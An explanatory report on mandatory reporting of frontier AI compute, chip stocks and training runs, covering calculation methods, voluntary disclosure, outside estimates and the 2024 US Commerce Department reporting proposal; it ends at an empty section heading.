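# Mandatory public reporting of frontier AI compute, chip stocks and training runs

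## What there is to report about AI computing

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on large fleets of specialised chips. The computing power this takes, usually called compute, is expensive and roughly indicates how capable the resulting models are. Mandatory reporting of compute is a legal duty to disclose how much of it a company owns or uses. It may apply to frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models, or to the cloud companies that rent chips to them. Some governments have begun to ask for these figures, mostly in confidence, and the public still relies largely on estimates.

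A reporting rule must specify who reports to whom, which quantity they report, and how often. Much of the rest depends on the quantity. One report can cover a training run because the run ends, but a company's stock of chips changes every month, so a figure for it is of little use without a date and a later figure to compare it with.

### The quantities

Laws that mention compute usually refer to a single training run, one continuous process in which a set of chips trains a model on data. Its size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal part, that the chips perform. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and several American rules use 10^26. A regulator can use this figure to rank a model against others before anyone has tested it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the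 European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends using training compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It advises against treating a given amount of compute as a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability.

It can also miss improvements that take little compute. One late stage in the training of Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. It raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues call that gain marginal, but they warn that similar techniques can strengthen particular capabilities substantially.

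Compute for all research and development is a broader measure, which includes the trial runs and abandoned ideas that come before a large run. Two companies could report the same figure for their best models while one of them ran ten times as many experiments, a difference that would matter to anyone trying to predict who will lead next year. A large run may be a small part of a developer's computing. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, across research, training and answering users.

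Chip stock, the number and type of AI chips that a company owns or controls at a given date, helps show what the company could do next. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google, according to the notes to Epoch AI's ownership estimates. Google divides its own chips among its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. A rule that required only owners to report their chip stocks would therefore cover Amazon but get almost nothing from Anthropic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that authorities check owners' declarations against the sales records of chip makers and distributors.

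Cluster capacity is the number of chips that can work together as one system, and it limits the largest run a company can finish in a given time. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each make up the same stock as one cluster of 100,000, but a developer must link the sites to use all the chips for one run. Linking sites may become normal. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, projects that if past trends continue, the leading system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power, more than a single location could easily supply. If companies spread runs over several sites, a rule that counts capacity site by site will understate it.

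Power capacity, in megawatts, is easier for outsiders to check, since a large site needs a grid connection or its own generators, and its cooling equipment is hard to hide. It is only a rough guide to compute, because newer chips do more work per watt. A rule also has to specify whether it means the rated power of the chips or the power drawn by the whole site. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. An H100, the Nvidia chip usually used as a yardstick, is rated at 700 watts, so 100,000 of them have a combined rating of 70 megawatts, and their site would draw about 140.

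Deployment volume is how much a company runs a trained model, measured in users, tokens (pieces of text) processed, or computation used to produce answers. It is the only quantity here that shows how widely a model is in ordinary use. It also matters for capability, because some recent models do better when they use more computation on each answer, and the training figure excludes that computation.

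| Quantity | Usual unit | Refers to | Who has the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of one training run | FLOP | One event | The developer |
| Compute of all research and development | FLOP per year | A period | The developer |
| Chip stock | Chips by type, or H100-equivalents | A date | The owner, and in part the chip seller |
| Cluster capacity | FLOP per second | A date | The data-centre operator |
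| Power capacity | Megawatts | A date | The operator and the electricity supplier |
| Deployment volume | Users, tokens or FLOP per month | A period | The developer, and in part its cloud provider |

### Calculating the compute of a training run

There are two common methods, and the European Commission (2025) sets out both in an annex to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

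training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Peak speed is in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Utilisation is the share of that peak which the chips achieve on average. Take 100,000 H100s with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s each, running for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

At 30% utilisation, the same run comes to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 50% to 3.8 × 10^26. Both figures exceed a threshold of 10^26, which this run passes at any utilisation above 13%. With a smaller cluster, utilisation could determine whether the run crosses the threshold. With 30,000 chips, the run comes to 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% and just under 1.2 × 10^26 at 50%.

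Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data to move through memory, or for calculations that have to happen in order. Erben and colleagues report that utilisation is usually 20 to 60% for language models, and that a leading run usually lasts two to four months. Peak speed also depends on numerical precision. The 989 trillion figure applies to 16-bit numbers, and halving the number of bits typically doubles the speed. The same cluster working in 8-bit numbers, at the same utilisation, would perform about 6.2 × 10^26 operations. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

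The model method needs no information about chips. It starts from the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets. For each token, a dense language model, which uses all its parameters every time, performs about two operations per parameter on the forward pass, when it makes a prediction. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much again. That makes six:

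training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The 100,000-chip run above would be enough to train a dense model with one trillion parameters on about 51 trillion tokens. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. The formula ignores some computation that grows with the length of the text. This made little difference for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

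Answering users with a dense model takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third of what training takes, because it requires only forward passes. Once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it did in training, the company has used about as much compute to run it as to train it.

The two methods can give different results. In a comparison of 23 estimates for models whose developers had published the necessary details, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission asks providers for an estimate that is accurate, in their best judgement, to within 30%, so the choice of method alone could shift an estimate by about that much. Erben and colleagues favour the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and doesn't require developers to reveal parameter counts and dataset sizes, which they may regard as trade secrets. They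 would keep the model method as a check, because a wide gap between the results may mean that a developer has left something out. They would also accept averages instead of logs for each chip, since some hardware in a cluster of 100,000 chips fails about every half hour and complete logs would be unwieldy.

Neither formula specifies which work counts as part of the training run. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The total excludes failed experiments, exploratory research that only informed the staff, safety testing, and the training of a larger "parent" model that the new one learned from, which can use a lot of compute. Without these rules, two honest developers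 could report quite different totals for the same work. A developer that uses the hardware method still has to keep excluded work on separate chips or in separate records, because chip-level measurements do not show which task used which operations.

### Adding up different chips

FLOP measure work done, while chip stocks are measured by capacity, in a unit that lets different chips, such as Google's and Nvidia's, be added together. The H100-equivalent is one such unit. It expresses any chip as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

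American export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers processed. For the H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A chip typically runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP is about the same at either precision, which leaves less room for argument over which speed to quote. Both units are based on peak speed and exclude memory and the links between chips, which also affect how well a cluster can train a model.

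### Who may see the figures

Disclosure can happen at three levels. A confidential report goes only to a government body. In aggregate publication, an agency releases totals that should not let readers work out any single company's figure, though this is hard to guarantee when only two or three companies report. Named publication makes each company's or facility's figure public.

California's SB 53 uses a compute threshold to determine which developers must file documents that are mainly about something other than compute. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, developers above the threshold must post transparency reports online. The largest must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk every three months. A compute threshold in a law therefore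 doesn't mean that anyone will learn a compute figure.

The argument for confidentiality is mainly about security. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a regulator holding these reports would have an unusually complete view of the field and be an attractive target for commercial and foreign spies. Even an employee who left the regulator for a company could take valuable knowledge along. But researchers outside government cannot check or use confidential reports, and an error in one may go uncorrected for years.

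### What reporting is for

Advocates of reporting have several purposes, and each calls for a different quantity. The most common purpose is oversight of risky training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the goal as ensuring that governments know of every frontier training run and that somebody has assessed its risks. It adds that the burden would be light, because only a few companies can carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year. The US Commerce Department gave a similar reason for its 2024 proposal on frontier models and computing clusters. It wanted to ensure that the technology was safe and could withstand cyberattacks, according to Shepardson's *US proposes requiring reporting for advanced AI, cloud providers*. Reports for this purpose must arrive early, preferably before the run starts, and can be confidential.

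Forecasters need data at regular intervals more than early warning. Sastry and colleagues compare this forecasting to the climate scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and industry-wide totals would be enough for much of it. Grid planners need to know megawatts by location, years before a data centre opens, and have little use for FLOP. Sastry and colleagues note that usage data can also help assess AI's environmental impact. A competition authority would look at each company's share of the chips and at who rents them to whom, and could study this information confidentially.

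Public accountability is harder to achieve when reports are confidential. California's legislature found that voluntary reporting by developers was uneven and that both the government and the public needed timely and accurate information, according to a passage reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of rules and compliance cases. A March 2026 bill in Congress would require developers of certain large models to disclose publicly how they train and evaluate them. The law firm Alston & Bird says the bill is meant to give the public transparency without regulating AI itself. A supporter of the bill says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* that disclosure would encourage companies to compete on safety. For that to happen, each company's information would have to be published under its name, because an industry total wouldn't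 show which companies were doing better than their rivals.

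## What companies disclose by choice and what outsiders estimate

A few companies publish their compute figures voluntarily. Others publish enough for outsiders to estimate some of the figures. A mandate adds only what the public cannot already get in these two ways.

### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The researchers asked 23 companies for a report on their flagship models. Seven agreed, or 30%, compared with 74% a year earlier, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched public documents. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed in 89% of cases. Companies could then respond to a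 draft, and their responses raised the average score by almost ten points, so the results partly reflect how much effort each company put into answering.

Nine of the questions concern compute. They cover the compute used for the final training run and for the whole project, including experiments; the run's duration; the number and type of chips; the compute provider; the run's energy use, carbon emissions and water use; and how the company divides compute among its teams. No question covers a company's total chip stock. A separate question covers how much people use the model, and no company gave detailed figures for that.

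*What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) reprints the scoring guidance, which does not require much precision. A company earns the point for its final run if it gives the total FLOP across all stages of training to one significant figure and describes how it measured or estimated that total. It could report 1 × 10^26 for any total from 0.95 to just under 1.5 × 10^26, so readers could not tell whether the model exceeds a 10^26 threshold. For hardware, it has to give the type of chip and a rounded number for that particular model. For duration, it has to give both calendar time and chip-hours. A company whose cloud provider holds a figure can still earn the point by saying so and naming the provider, so a company can get full marks without giving a number for every item.

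| Company | Compute questions met, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 4 |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 2 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 1 |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0 |

Nine companies named their compute provider. That was the only point for Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI, each of which named itself. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell models to businesses, disclosed the compute used for the final training run.

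IBM and Writer have disclosed what their models cost, though neither trains models on the scale of OpenAI or Google. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million. The final pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data, accounted for $2 million of that. Writer put the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million. Wan and colleagues point out that the models with the highest estimated compute come from the developers that disclose least.

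Outsiders can sometimes estimate training compute despite a low score. DeepSeek gave no FLOP figure that met the rules, but it disclosed the chips it used and how long the run lasted, so anyone can apply the hardware method with an assumed utilisation.

Google said it withheld FLOP figures because, combined with parameter counts and other details, they could reveal its approach to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anyone who knows a dense model's training compute and number of training tokens can use the model method to calculate its number of parameters. This objection is weaker for a rounded FLOP figure alone, since many combinations of model size and data give the same total. It is weaker still for a confidential report, where the remaining concern is a leak. Anthropic said only that the information was proprietary, an answer it gave to 27 of the 100 questions.

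### Changes from one release to the next

Companies that disclose by choice can stop doing so. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its flagship model, along with energy and emissions. In 2025 it reported none of these. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025.

The average score on the overall index fell from 58 to 41 over the same year. This drop is a poor measure of how much disclosure declined, because 55 of the 100 questions were new, the researchers had tightened others, and they had added companies that disclose little. Still, of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower in 2025.

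In an October 2026 study, Islam and Zaman tested more directly whether disclosure persists, using a fixed set of questions. They applied 24 of the index's questions, including four about compute, to what developers had published about pretraining for 41 releases from 17 families of open models. ChatGPT produced provisional scores, and both authors checked every one. The second author worked from the existing records, so the study has no independent measure of the scoring's reliability.

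Of the 24 releases that could be compared with the previous one in the same family, 11 scored lower, six scored higher and seven scored the same. On the compute questions, later releases lost ten points that their predecessors had earned and gained six new ones. DeepSeek's first three entries each scored 6 out of 24, and its latest, V4-Flash, scored 3. OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, matched OLMo 2's total score but lost the point for the compute of the final run, even though the institute releases its training code.

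Only two of the 41 releases earned the point for training compute, while 19 earned the point for chips and 17 named a provider. The count of two understates disclosure, because the rule that developers must explain their method excludes some usable figures. Meta stated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 without explaining its method, so it did not earn the point, even though the model method gives the same number. A developer could also lose a point without being secretive, because older documents counted only if the developer said they still applied. The study excludes closed models, whose developers do not release the trained parameters, and these include most of the largest training runs.

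### How outsiders make their estimates

For training compute, Epoch AI uses the hardware and model methods with whatever the developer has published. Partial information can be enough. For Llama 4, Meta no longer gave the number of chips, but it did give 7.38 million hours of H100 time for pretraining. The hardware method needs only the product of chips and hours, so at 40% utilisation the calculation is:

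7.38 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The estimate ranges from 0.5 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for utilisations of 20 to 60%. It is the total for all the models in the release and assumes 16-bit numbers. An outsider can get the order of magnitude this way, but could not tell whether a single run of that size had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales from the company's revenue. It divides the revenue among chip types using Nvidia's remarks in its earnings reports, then uses estimated prices to convert the amounts into numbers of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, Nvidia has disclosed more about its sales than the other chip companies. *AI Chip Sales* includes 90% confidence intervals where Epoch AI can model the uncertainty.

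Some steps in these estimates depend on information that happens to become public. Epoch AI needed to know how many of Nvidia's chips were H200s, a version of the H100 with faster memory. A US export rule from January 2026 caps H200 exports to China at 50% of cumulative US sales, and Bloomberg reported that shipments to China could reach one million. Epoch AI assumed that this reported maximum equaled the cap, inferred US sales of about two million, and used that figure as one of six data points for fitting a curve.

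The supply of components provides a check on estimates of AI chip sales, because an estimate that implies more components than the industry made must be wrong. Epoch AI estimates this supply from the wafer revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, reports of packaging capacity, and disclosures by memory suppliers.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first total, which was more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. A few months later, Epoch AI put it at around 20 million. Such totals soon become outdated. *AI chips*, a collection of Epoch AI's findings up to November 2026, estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter, twice the second-quarter amount. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

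These growth rates depend on the unit used. When Epoch AI accounted for memory and communication between chips as well as compute, it found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A government that required reports only in H100-equivalents would miss that difference.

Epoch AI uses company disclosures and analysts' estimates to estimate who owns the chips. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures track ownership, not use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user.

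In September 2026 Epoch AI began to publish separate estimates of chip use for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence laboratory and SpaceXAI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* explains that the estimates draw on the developers' statements about power capacity where these exist, and otherwise on financial filings and analysts' work. They come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain quantity many times from a plausible range and records how far the results spread. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), each developer's estimate and every intermediate quantity has a 90% credible interval, so readers can substitute their own assumptions. The intervals reflect only the uncertainties included in the model.

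Data centres leave more physical evidence. Epoch AI uses satellite images, construction permits and company statements to estimate a site's power, and from that its number of chips. Its mid-2026 estimate for the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, was about 1.1 gigawatts and roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 1,570 watts per H100-equivalent, close to the 1,400 watts expected at a site full of H100s, so the two figures are at least consistent. New Carlisle was then the largest known AI data centre, but by November Epoch AI ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest.

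### From two sites to a company's chip count

Epoch AI's estimate for Trainium2, an AI chip designed by Amazon, relies on indirect evidence. Amazon uses the chip mostly in its own cloud, so there is no sales revenue to divide by a price, and the researchers start from data centres instead. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, Amazon and Anthropic had built two very large data centres with an estimated 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by January 2026.

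The researchers then judge that these sites hold perhaps about 50% of all Trainium2 chips in use. Dividing 1.3 million by 0.5 gives a total of 2.6 million chips. If the true share were 40%, the total would be about 3.3 million, and if it were 60%, about 2.2 million. This range of about a million chips reflects only uncertainty about the share, not any error in the count at the two sites.

Epoch AI has two other pieces of evidence. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024, but that number covers a different period and mixes several types of chip. Another firm, SemiAnalysis, has published estimates of how fast Trainium volumes grew, but not the volumes themselves. These estimates can show whether 2.6 million is plausible but fall far short of confirming it, which Amazon could do from its own records.

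### What outsiders cannot see

The largest gap in public information is the training compute of recent closed models. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In the same summary, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, starting from Grok 4, a leading run in mid-2026 would have used 2 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

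The summary had no estimate for any closed model from 2026. An estimate for an individual model may exist elsewhere, but none had replaced Grok 4 at the top of the list. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing enough for an estimate, or they may have put more of their compute into other work. Outsiders cannot tell from the public record which happened, or whether training is still growing at the old rate.

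Outsiders have just as much trouble telling how a company splits its compute between research and serving customers. Epoch AI counts research, training and answering users together, because power use and spending do not show what the chips are doing. Two companies with the same number of chips would look alike from outside if one used 80% of them to answer users and the other used 20%, although the second would have four times as much compute left for developing new models. IBM's cost breakdown shows that a developer can publish similar information.

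Runs that never lead to a release leave even less evidence. If the world had 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, OpenAI's estimated share of 10 to 15% would be 1.5 to 2.25 million. A run on 100,000 H100s would have used 4 to 7% of that total, far less than the 750,000 gap between the low and high estimates. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's total is therefore too imprecise to show whether such a run took place.

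### Are estimates good enough?

A mandate is arguably unnecessary because Epoch AI already publishes figures for named companies, at no cost to them. This argument is fairly strong for industry totals. Compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so if the true total were 30% above the estimate, the estimate would be only about three months behind. Forecasters can tolerate an error of that size. An official survey would take time to collect, and its results might come out later than the estimate or stay confidential.

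The argument is much weaker for a single training run. A regulator deciding whether a model's training run exceeds 10^26 FLOP needs a figure from the developer before the model is a year old.

Estimates also depend on disclosures that other rules already require. Local authorities require permits, securities law requires company accounts, and the H200 calculation relied on an export rule. Epoch AI would know far less without these records. Voluntary disclosures are less secure because companies can stop making them, as AI21 Labs and OpenAI did with figures they had published a year before. A developer that wanted to hide its progress could do the same, and its incentive would be strongest when the information was most important.

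Companies that disclose nothing can also distort the estimates for everyone. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimated that training 5,227 popular open models emitted 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, plus or minus 24,000 (40%). Where information was missing, it used patterns from well-documented models or rough assumptions. Using this approach for frontier developers would mean inferring OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices from those of companies like IBM and Writer, which train much smaller models.

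No one can say how reliable the stated error ranges are, either. Nine out of ten of Epoch AI's 90% intervals should contain the true figure, but companies seldom publish that figure afterwards. Even occasional official totals would let researchers check and correct their methods. If the totals stayed confidential, only government staff could check the estimates against them.

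## The US Commerce Department survey and proposed quarterly reports

The US government tried to set up regular reporting on frontier AI in 2024. In January the Commerce Department sent AI developers a compulsory survey, and in September it proposed quarterly reports. Both steps followed from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the quarterly reports never began. The proposal is still worth studying because the department worked out thresholds, deadlines and confidentiality in detail.

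### The executive order and the first survey

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and trustworthy development of AI, on 30 October 2023. It created two reporting duties, which the Commerce Department summarised in its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). First, companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to develop them, had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected the training process. They also had to report who held a model's weights (its parameters), how they kept the weights secure, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour and other flaws. Second, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

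The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Before training, a developer can't be sure whether a model will meet that last condition, but it can check whether the run will pass the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

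The 10^26 threshold in later American laws comes from this order. The department wrote in September 2024 that the threshold was higher than the compute used for all or virtually all models then in use, so the duty applied mostly to future models. Grok 4, released in mid-2025, used about five times that much compute, Epoch AI estimates. Under the order, the Commerce Secretary was to update the thresholds as needed.

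The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys defence industries, issued the survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order. The bureau sent it to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. That description would not have included a cloud company that owned a large cluster but had no such plans. The bureau's press release for the later proposal, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls this a pilot survey. Neither the press release nor the proposed rule gives the number of companies that answered or any totals from their answers.

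### How the quarterly reports would have worked

The department published its proposal on 11 September 2024. Any American company or individual would have had to report a training run above 10^26 operations, or a plan to carry one out within six months. The same applied to acquiring or building a cluster whose machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second and could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second in total. The rule covered the foreign branches of American companies, and its definition of a company could include universities and research centres. It did not mention subsidiaries that American companies had set up under foreign law.

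The procedure began with an email to the bureau, which would reply with questions.

| What the company had to send | When |
|---|---|
| Notice of large runs and clusters, including plans for the next six months | 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January |
| Answers to the bureau's questions | Within 30 days of receiving them |
| A corrected version of an incomplete notice or answer | Within 14 days of the bureau's request |
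| Answers to further questions of clarification | Within 7 days, unless the bureau allowed more time |
| Confirmation that it had nothing to report | Every quarter, for seven quarters after its last notice |

Suppose a company decided in March to start a large run in September. Its 15 April notice would have to cover everything it planned until 15 October, so the bureau would hear of the run about five months before it began. The bureau would then send questions, but the rule set no deadline for sending them. If they arrived on 1 May, the company would have until 31 May to answer. After its last large run or cluster, the company would have to confirm each quarter that it had nothing to report. It could stop after seven confirmations in a row, 21 months after its last notice.

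The bureau would have had less warning of a run that a company planned quickly. If a company decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 June, its first notice would have been due on 15 July, when the run would have been going for more than six weeks and was possibly half over. Developers probably plan most runs of this size well ahead because they need so many chips, but a company that already had the chips could move fast. The bureau asked for comments on whether quarterly was the right frequency for notices.

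Training consists largely of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. The rule counted each such step as two operations, as the usual formulas for training compute do. If it had counted each step as one, developers could have done twice as much training before reaching the threshold.

The rule was less clear about where a training run begins and ends. It defined a run as any process by which a model learns from data, and listed both pretraining and fine-tuning as examples. A developer might use 0.8 × 10^26 operations for pretraining and another 0.4 × 10^26 for later training of the same model. This would exceed the threshold only if the two stages counted as one run. The European Commission's method avoids this problem by adding the stages together.

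### How many chips make a large cluster

Dividing the cluster threshold by the peak speed of one H100 converts it into chips:

10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision

10^20 ÷ (1,979 × 10^12) ≈ 50,500 H100s at 8-bit precision

The proposed rule counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying their precision in bits. A company with 75,000 H100s in one cluster would be at 74% of the threshold on the 16-bit calculation and 148% on the 8-bit one, so the company and the bureau could reasonably disagree about whether it had to report.

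The rule referred to the theoretical maximum "for AI training", which suggests using the fastest precision at which a chip can train a model. But the owner could reply that its customers train in 16-bit numbers. The range of possible figures would be even wider for chips that also work in 4-bit numbers, if 4-bit operations counted as training. The bureau could have avoided this ambiguity by naming a precision or by using total processing performance, a measure from its own export rules that hardly changes with the number of bits.

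The proposed rule did exclude another way of doubling the figure by specifying speeds without sparsity, a feature that lets some chips skip part of the arithmetic when many of the numbers are zero. Manufacturers often advertise the higher speed that sparsity allows. Precision matters less for the training threshold, because a cluster working in 8-bit numbers just reaches 10^26 operations sooner.

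The proposal also changed which machines belonged to one cluster. The executive order required all the machines to be in a single data centre, with links of more than 100 gigabits per second (quoted in Chaudhry, 2024, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a public comment for the non-profit Future of Life Institute). The proposed rule raised the speed to 300 and dropped the words about a single data centre. Two sites with 60,000 H100s each would both fall short of the threshold at 16-bit precision under the order, but could count as one reportable cluster under the proposed rule if the link between them was fast enough. The rule still referred to "data center networking", though, so an owner might have disputed whether a long-distance link qualified.

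A developer could exceed the training threshold on a cluster much smaller than the reporting threshold for clusters. About 32,500 H100s running at 40% utilisation would perform 10^26 16-bit operations in 90 days. The developer would have to report this run, though the owner would not have to report the cluster. A cluster exactly at the cluster threshold could do the same work in 29 days. The largest sites have since far exceeded that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle has roughly seven times the threshold capacity.

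### What the bureau would have learned

The executive order required cluster owners to report their clusters' location and total computing power. The proposed rule repeated this requirement in its introduction but left it out of the list of topics the bureau would ask about. That list covered plans for training dual-use foundation models, the security of that training, who held the weights and how they protected them, and red-team results. It also covered other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities or risks of concern to national security.

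The listed topics did not include the number of chips, their location, a cluster's speed or a run's total FLOP. A developer could therefore have met the written requirements by reporting that a run would exceed 10^26 FLOP without saying by how much. The topics were a minimum, and the bureau could have added questions about all of these, but a company reading the rule could not have known whether it would.

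The order also differed from the rule on clusters, because it applied to anyone who possessed one, while the rule's operative text applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one, all of which are events. A company that had bought its chips before the rule took effect might have argued that it had no event to report. The rule's introduction refers to companies that "have developed" clusters, which suggests that the bureau wanted to include existing ones, but the operative text, not the introduction, would have bound the companies.

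The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two working weeks per quarter for one employee. With five, it is 1,000 hours each, or about half of one employee's year. The bureau gave no breakdown, and the actual hours would have depended on how many questions it asked. Even so, the cost would have been small for a company able to pay for a run of 10^26 operations.

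The public would not have seen the reports. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the law behind the proposal, bars the department from disclosing such information unless the president finds that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. The bureau offered no plan to release totals either.

The bureau called the information extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it safely. But under its proposed procedure, companies would email notice of planned training runs to an ordinary departmental address.

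### The Defense Production Act

The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct parts of American industry for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the 1950 Act's best-known powers, such as requiring companies to fill government orders first and paying for extra production of critical goods. The AI reports were based on section 705, which allows the president to require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony where necessary to administer the Act. This power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

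A 2012 executive order delegated this power to the Commerce Department. The bureau uses it to survey industries, often at the request of the Defense Department or other agencies. The questions usually cover topics such as production, employment, supply chains and research spending. The bureau planned to collect the AI reports under its existing approval for such surveys.

To fit AI into this framework, the bureau had to explain why defence planners needed to know about the safety of commercial models. It said that companies already used AI in military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and that more capable models could improve these products. The government therefore needed to know how many companies were developing such models or had the hardware to do so. The bureau asked about testing and security because unreliable models could cause accidents and insecure ones could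 be open to sabotage. Finally, it argued that it needed red-team results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and models that could copy themselves because adversaries might use the models to develop weapons, and the defence industry had to prepare for this.

Critics of the order objected that this stretched the Act. They argued that Congress had passed the Act to secure military supplies, and that the president was using it to supervise a civilian technology for safety reasons. Some members of Congress had made a similar complaint about President Biden's use of the Act for clean energy, according to the Congressional Research Service.

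The strength of this argument depends on the information requested. The number of American companies with enough hardware to train a frontier model is a fact about industrial capacity, much like the subjects of the bureau's other surveys. The results of a test of whether a chatbot can help a terrorist are much less like those subjects. The bureau's reasoning on misuse could apply to almost any technology with dangerous uses. Quarterly reports with no end date also resemble supervision more than an industry study. However, section 705 gives the president a great deal of discretion, and its reference to industry studies is part of a broader power. The rule never took effect, so no court had to decide how far that power goes.

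A president could use the Act immediately, without a new law from Congress. But the Act's confidentiality provision would apply to the reports, and a later president could drop the programme just as quickly.

### Comments from supporters of reporting

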